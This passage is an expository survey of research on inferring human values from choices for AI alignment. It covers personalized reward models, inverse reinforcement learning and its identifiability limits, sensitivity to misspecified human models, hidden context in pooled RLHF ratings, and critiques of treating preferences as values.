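A questionnaire score therefore predicts someone's choices between gambles poorly compared with a number estimated from her choices between other gambles, though it may better predict whether she smokes.

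### Do a few weights describe each rater of AI answers?

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is reading it. To allow for differences between people, researchers have proposed models with a few shared scores and a short list of weights for each person:

score for person u = wᵤ₁r₁ + wᵤ₂r₂ + … + wᵤₖrₖ

Each r is a score that a shared model gives to the answer, and each w is how much this person cares about that score. Describing a new user then takes only k numbers, which a handful of ratings might be enough to estimate. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the shared scores and the weights together. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead finds the principal components of the differences between preferred and rejected answers. Some of these components seem to match qualities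 such as helpfulness, safety or humor.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested how many shared scores are useful on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. With 40 ratings per person, using more than six scores brought little further improvement. Extra scores can also help by better describing what all raters like, so this result doesn't establish that raters differ in about six ways.

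Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separated the two effects by splitting each person's weights into an average and a personal part:

wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ

They fitted versions of the model with between one and 20 shared scores to 200 users of Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. The model predicted about 67% of new comparisons correctly, three percentage points better than the standard reward model it started from. Setting every δᵤ to zero changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The number of shared scores made no difference, and personal weights didn't improve predictions even for people with at least 250 comparisons. For users the model hadn't seen before, weights learned from five comparisons were about one percentage point less accurate than the average weights.

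Eldagla and colleagues also found out why *LoRe* had reported much higher accuracy. Its published code put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers but not the preferred ones, so a model could pick the preferred answer from the punctuation. After the researchers fixed this, accuracy on new comparisons fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the standard reward model. Accuracy of 98% would be implausible for such ratings because raters often change their answers.

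A method may find no personal differences because it is bad at finding them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore altered the PRISM data to give two groups of users opposite preferences, like the raters who split over length. Personal weights were then right 88% of the time, compared with 57% for a single set of weights. So the method would probably have detected strongly opposed groups like these, but it could still have missed weaker differences, or ones that the underlying language model doesn't represent in a simple way.

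Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) give evidence of such weaker differences in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They measured 12 features of the answers in PRISM, such as length and the use of lists, and estimated how much each affected the ratings of 1,396 people. People differed most over length, which had an average weight of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 91% of people favor longer answers, though some do so more strongly than others. A pooled model will therefore often rank two answers correctly both for people who like length a little and for people who like it a lot.

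The table compares the gains in accuracy from better shared models with those from personal information.

| Dataset | What the researchers added | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Better shared weights | 3.0 |
| Community Alignment | Personal weights | about 0 |
| PRISM | A stronger pooled model | 1.11 |
| PRISM | The most useful personal information | 0.13 |

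People who talked with personalized models also found them only slightly better than a shared one. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 of the PRISM participants back after two years to compare four language models without knowing which was which. The researchers tuned one model on everybody's ratings and another with a separate set of weights for each person. Participants preferred both to an untuned model and to one given a written description of them, but the personal weights added only a marginal gain over the pooled ratings. Some people's tastes may have changed in the two years, which would make the old weights less useful.

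Too little data is part of the problem in PRISM, where the typical person had only six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the correlation between the two estimates averaged 0.02. In simulations where people really did differ by as much as Chen and colleagues had found, the correlation for the weight on length was still only 0.04. At that rate, it would take roughly 60 conversations per person to estimate that weight with a reliability of 0.5.

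Asking people about their preferences may be a quicker way to learn them. People who had asked for shorter answers in written feedback on other conversations put less weight on length, but general priorities, such as how much someone valued factual answers over creative ones, were poor predictors of that weight. Adding the written feedback produced the 0.13-point gain in the table. It was the only one of 12 additions with a confidence interval entirely above zero, and with 12 comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

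## What can be learned about values from noisy, context-dependent choices?

A model can predict what someone will choose without showing what she wants. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict people's choices, from inverse models, which infer goals from choices. Prospect theory, BEAST and the networks trained on choices13k are forward models. A machine that acts on people's values also needs an inverse model.

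Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. While ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and has a machine learn how to act, the inverse problem starts with actions, such as a record of someone driving, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. For anyone trying to find out what people value, it matters a great deal whether the inferred reward is what the driver really wanted. It doesn't matter to engineers who only want a machine to imitate the driver, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

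The learner needs a rule that connects rewards to actions. The simplest is that people always take the best action. A more forgiving rule, called Boltzmann rationality, is that they take better actions exponentially more often:

P(a) ∝ e^(βQ(a))

Q(a) is the total reward a person can expect if she takes action a and acts well afterward, and β controls how consistent her choices are. With two options, this is the same formula used to convert values into choice rates for gambles and for ratings of AI answers. Most work in the field also assumes that people are neutral toward risk and discount future rewards at a constant rate, although psychologists have long had evidence against both assumptions.

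### One habit, several explanations

To infer what someone wants, a learner has to assume something about how well she pursues it. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the learner assumes nothing about this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behavior and contains all her skills, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits her behavior if p(R) = π, where π is what she would do in every possible situation. They suppose the learner already knows π exactly, so watching her for longer can't help.

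Suppose a woman always takes tea when she could have coffee. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Her reward | Her planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| No goal | 0 for everything | Takes tea whatever the rewards are |

Similar explanations exist for any behavior. The planner in the last row ignores rewards, so it would fit equally well with any reward function. A machine that acts on the wrong reward function could do great harm. Mindermann and Armstrong use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, under at least one reward function it can't rule out, it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

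Scientists who have many theories for the same data usually prefer the shortest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this won't help here. They measure length by Kolmogorov complexity, and their argument has four steps:

1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the behavior. So any pair that fits must be about as long as the shortest description of the behavior, or longer.
2. The "no goal" pair consists of that shortest description plus a short instruction to ignore rewards. It is therefore within a few bits of the shortest pair.
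3. Any sensible pair has a mirror image, in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. It fits the same behavior and is about as long.
4. The sensible pair is probably longer than the "no goal" pair, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are.

The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few symbols. The fourth is a conjecture. To support it, Mindermann and Armstrong describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of what these people wanted would have to include the size of this bias for each product. Philosophers and economists have also spent a very long time looking for a simple way to separate goals from mistakes, without finding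 one.

This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A pair that identifies mistakes contains information that the behavior alone doesn't, but it could still be the shortest way to produce the behavior. Similarly, the shortest program for a long record of planetary positions may well contain the law of gravity, even though the law also covers orbits that no planet has followed. If people have something like goals and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest description of their behavior may include both the goals and the imperfections.

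The mirror-image explanation, which reverses both signs, is harder to rule out. If a learner halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, and the reversal takes ten extra bits, the sensible explanation will be about 1,000 times as likely as its mirror image. But the reversal may take no extra bits in a language where "take the lowest" is as short a command as "take the highest". Because the two explanations also predict exactly the same choices, neither completeness nor description length could then separate them, however much data researchers collected.

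Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what behavior counts as roughly rational. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. Some of the assumptions may take little information to state. For example, a single bit is enough to rule out the mirror image, though many less extreme misreadings would remain.

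Other evidence about people can help too, such as what they say they want and what they later regret. The tea drinker could tell the learner that she likes tea. But talking is also behavior, and an anti-rational explanation can cover it by adding that she always says the opposite of what she wants. Her statement therefore helps only a learner that assumes people usually mean what they say, which is a modest assumption that people make every day. Ho and Griffiths describe how psychologists have begun to build computational models of how people infer each other's goals, which could give machines more assumptions of this kind. But people's judgments of motives differ between cultures, so choosing whose judgments to copy would itself require an assumption about values.

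A third reply is to learn people's biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) by training a neural network planner on behavior from many similar tasks. They still had to give the network a starting point, either tasks with known rewards or the assumption that people are close to noisily rational. The benefit was small, partly because the network planned less precisely than an exact method would.

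### What a 75% choice rate can mean

Even if a learner knows which option someone prefers, noise can hide how strongly she prefers it. Suppose she chooses A over B 75% of the time. Under Boltzmann rationality with β set to 1, the gap in value is

ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1

so A is worth about 1.1 noise units more than B, a mild preference. But someone who guesses half the time and otherwise always chooses A has the same choice rate, because 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100% = 75%. Her preference could be as strong as you like. If B came with a bonus worth 2 units, the first person would be better off with B, while the second might still be much better off with A.

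A researcher can tell these two people apart by observing more choices. If A became much better, the rate at which the first person chose it would rise toward 100%, while the second person's would stay at 75%.

When people choose less consistently between options that are closer in value, their inconsistency reveals how strong their preferences are. Suppose a person always chooses A over B and B over C. From those choices, a learner can't tell whether she would rather have B for certain or a coin flip between A and C. Suppose instead that she chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Under the logistic choice rule, A is worth 0.4 units more than B, and C is worth 2.2 units less. The coin flip is therefore worth 0.9 units less than B on average, so a machine choosing for her should pick B.

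This works only if the noise follows the rule that the learner assumes, but a mistake about the overall amount of noise is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner with the wrong β still correctly ranks all possible ways of behaving. In the examples above, doubling β would halve every gap and leave their proportions unchanged.

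Guessing does more damage, because a learner who doesn't know about it will underestimate large gaps in value more than small ones. This would happen, for example, if someone guessed half the time and followed the Boltzmann rule otherwise.

| True gap | Choice rate without guessing | Choice rate with guessing | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 98% | 74% | 1.05 |

Suppose the learner can give her three benefits worth 1 unit each in exchange for a loss worth 4 units. She would refuse, since 3 is less than 4. But the benefits add up to 1.41 under the inferred values and the loss is 1.05, so the learner would accept on her behalf. Noise that grows with the complexity of a choice would cause similar errors, making strong preferences between complicated options look weak.

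### How wrong can the model of the chooser be?

Systematic biases can mislead a learner more than noise does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as shortsightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In one example, a person on a grid can walk to a large reward or to a smaller one nearby. If she is shortsighted and looks only four steps ahead, she doesn't notice the large reward and walks to the small one. A learner that models her as noisily rational will infer that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one. In many of the simulations, treating a biased person as merely noisy led to worse conclusions than ignoring her behavior.

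A person's bias can make their rewards easier to infer if the learner knows about it. For seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, Chan and colleagues found at least one setting in which a learner with the right model of the person learned more about the reward from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. In a driving simulation, the learner had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had, a total of two bits of uncertainty. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two other cars whatever her reward was, and the learner gained less than 0.01 bits. When she planned only three, she left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the learner gained about one bit. The shortsighted driver's actions depended more on her reward, so they revealed more about it.

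The learner didn't need a perfect model of the bias. It often did much better than the noisy-rational learner when it was given the type of bias but not its strength. It also did better when it modeled the wrong kind of shortsightedness. All the people were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers have no independent record of a real person's true rewards to check the learner's estimates against.

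Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general guarantee that a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. They first proved that there isn't one. When actions can vary continuously, one can take any set of observed actions and invent a person who differs from the assumed model by as little as one likes, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This person's peculiarities have to occur at exactly the actions that the learner happened to observe, so Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they proved that

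expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

Here c measures how sharply choices respond to changes in the reward. The condition roughly rules out people who already prefer chocolate to vanilla but switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Many natural biases satisfy it, though Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

The model's error in this formula is, apart from the choice of units, the average number of extra bits the model would need to record each choice if it were given the true reward. Nobody knows the true reward, so compressing choices better does not guarantee a better estimate of what people want. A model can fit the choices perfectly with the wrong reward, as the anti-rational explanation of the tea drinker does. The formula's guarantee is also weak for anything that hardly affects people's choices, because c is then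 close to zero.

Hong and colleagues tested the idea on ten people who played a version of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner inferred the pad's position from their play, using a model of how people play the game. The researchers started with a model of near-perfect play and gradually changed it to match how people really played. The learner's estimates improved as the model did, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the estimate.

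Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, came to a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order and 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. The distance between the true and inferred rewards can reach 0.5 if the learner is even slightly wrong about either how much a person discounts future rewards or what her actions lead to.

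Suppose a learner assumes that a person counts a reward one step later at 90% of its value. Under that assumption, an extra reward of 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it on the next step cancel out, so the learner can't tell whether she gets them. It may therefore infer a reward function that includes both. If the correct figure is 91%, the penalty counts for 910, and a machine pursuing the inferred reward would treat every visit to the room as a loss of 10, even if she didn't mind the room at all. With larger amounts, the loss could outweigh all her real preferences.

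The two groups of researchers reached different conclusions largely because their learners considered different sets of rewards. In the Lunar Lander test, the learner had to find a single number, so it couldn't have inferred a reward for entering a room. Chan's learners chose from at most 64 possible rewards in the random environments and from four in the driving test. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend in any way on where the person is, what she does and where she ends up. They criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. But Skalse and Abate's own results describe the worst case, and a learner designed to favor small or simple rewards would be unlikely to add two huge amounts that cancel. They acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward isn't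 excluded.

Learning values from people's choices would be much safer if those values were compressible, because a learner could search only short reward functions and still find the right one. If human values are complex, as some people think, this restriction would exclude the true reward function.

### What pooled ratings hide

A reward model usually learns from the combined answers of many raters, without information about who gave which answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's data, such as a rater's identity, mood or instructions.

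One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for poorer students. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit from some other answer, while the remaining 20% gain 10 units from information about the grant. The grant information is worth 2 units per user on average and the other answer only 0.8. But 80% of users prefer the other answer, so a reward model trained on their comparisons gives the grant information the lower score.

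Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model, trained on enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. This rule can rank an answer first even when most raters prefer a different one. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so the model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A.

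| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C, it would rank A first. Nobody prefers C to B, so C acts like a decoy in the model's ranking, even though every rater has a fixed order of preference. A rater who wants a particular answer to win may therefore do better by misreporting how she ranks the others.

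As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. The data given to the model didn't identify the two groups, but its estimates still showed that relevant information was missing, and its scores were most uncertain where the two goals conflicted. Some users get chatbots to give harmful answers by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. Penalizing answers with uncertain scores made the model much less likely to prefer those harmful answers.

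When AI systems are trained on ratings, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters may also disagree because they have different beliefs about what the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short route along a cliff or a long, safe one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short route, while one who expects it to make mistakes will prefer the long one, even if both put the same value on time and human life. If the first rater is wrong about the car, it may learn from that rater to take a route it can't drive safely.

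In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues changed human raters' beliefs about a machine's abilities, and the raters' preferences changed significantly. In simulations, results were usually best when raters' beliefs were close to what the machine could actually learn to do. A learner that ignores these beliefs will mistake differences in what raters think the machine can do for differences in their values.

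Pooled ratings can't show what kind of disagreement there is. If raters split evenly between two answers, everyone may be choosing at random, two groups may hold firm and opposite views, or nobody may have a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proved that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many are collected. A survey can distinguish them if it asks the same person twice and lets people say that they have no preference.

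| Reason for a 50/50 split | Two different raters disagree | One rater changes her answer | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two groups with firm views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Developers would respond differently in each case. They might average out the noise, give the two groups different answers, or ask for more information. In less extreme cases, Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement as

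lasting disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between raters − disagreement of raters with themselves)

If two raters disagree 40% of the time and each changes her own answer 25% of the time, their lasting disagreement is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method assumes that only a rater's lasting views link her first answer to her second. If raters remember what they chose and repeat it, random answers will look like firm opinions. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on artificial data, so it isn't yet clear how serious this problem is. Repeating questions also can't distinguish a lasting value from a lasting mistake, because a rater who always overestimates the car will give the same answer both times.

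### Which choices should count when they conflict?

Repetition averages out noise, but it doesn't resolve a conflict between contexts. In one of Frederick's experiments, adding a decoy raised the share of people who chose the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. At least 14% of people would therefore choose differently depending on whether the decoy was present, and a learner has to decide which of their choices to treat as evidence of their values.

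A model could trust the choices that people make after careful thought. This works well when nearly everyone agrees on what the mistake was. Few people would defend choosing a gamble because a worse one, the decoy, was next to it, and in Crosetto and Gaudeul's experiment the decoy's influence faded as people had time to reconsider. Other conflicts remain even after people think them over. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of problems with the same structure as the Dow Jones bets. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A person's considered choice may therefore depend on which arguments they have heard.

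Averaging over contexts avoids calling any choice a mistake, but the result depends on how often each context appears in the data. If half the menus include the decoy, 21% of people on average choose the $516 gamble. A seller who adds the decoy to every menu can raise this to 28%, and a learner that uses the average would then estimate that people value the gamble more. An average is more reasonable when the contexts are a fair sample of the situations a person will face and nobody has picked them to influence her.

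The most cautious rule is to infer a preference only when it appears in every context. Many of the students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. A learner following this rule would leave those two bets unranked, though it could still rank both above a third bet that ranked below them in every comparison. It would make fewer errors but have no answer in many cases where a machine has to act.

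All three rules fit the same record of choices, so a learner can't use the record to choose among them. Each is a normative assumption of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong describe. A sensible compromise would be to discount an influence that people reject once they know about it. If they don't reject it, or their views keep changing, the learner could ask again or leave the options unranked.

### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

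A machine might not learn what people value even from a complete and consistent set of their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues against equating preferences with values, partly because a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. For example, a reward model trained on the Community Alignment ratings could learn that people dislike sustainability, when the raters probably only disliked answers that changed the subject to it.

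Another objection is that some values may have no common scale. Someone may be unable to rank a career as a musician against one as a teacher. If she considered them exactly equal, an extra $100 a year for teaching should make her prefer it, but it probably wouldn't. A utility function has to give each career a number, so it can't represent her inability to rank them. A forced choice hides this inability too, because her answers would look like those of someone who is indifferent.

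Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that expected utility theory requires preferences to be consistent but not acceptable, so even a cruel person's preferences can satisfy it. They would rather align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people it affects agree on those standards.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) built on this critique by examining 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. Most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. Ahmed and colleagues warn that this can reduce complex, culturally dependent ideas to choices between two options.

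There is still a good case for using preferences. Claims about what people prefer are much easier to check than claims about their deeper values, because they can be tested by predicting people's next choices. Relying on preferences also gives developers less room to substitute their own ideas of what is good for other people's. The proposed alternative, agreeing on standards for an assistant, needs preferences too, because people have to say which standards they would rather have.

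The first two objections apply mainly to how narrowly developers collect preferences. Researchers can ask people for their reasons, let them choose between general rules as well as particular answers, and let them say when they can't rank two options. More data of this kind wouldn't answer the objection about which preferences are acceptable. If most raters enjoyed jokes that humiliated a minority, their ratings would accurately reflect their preferences, but someone would still have to decide whether an AI system should tell such jokes.
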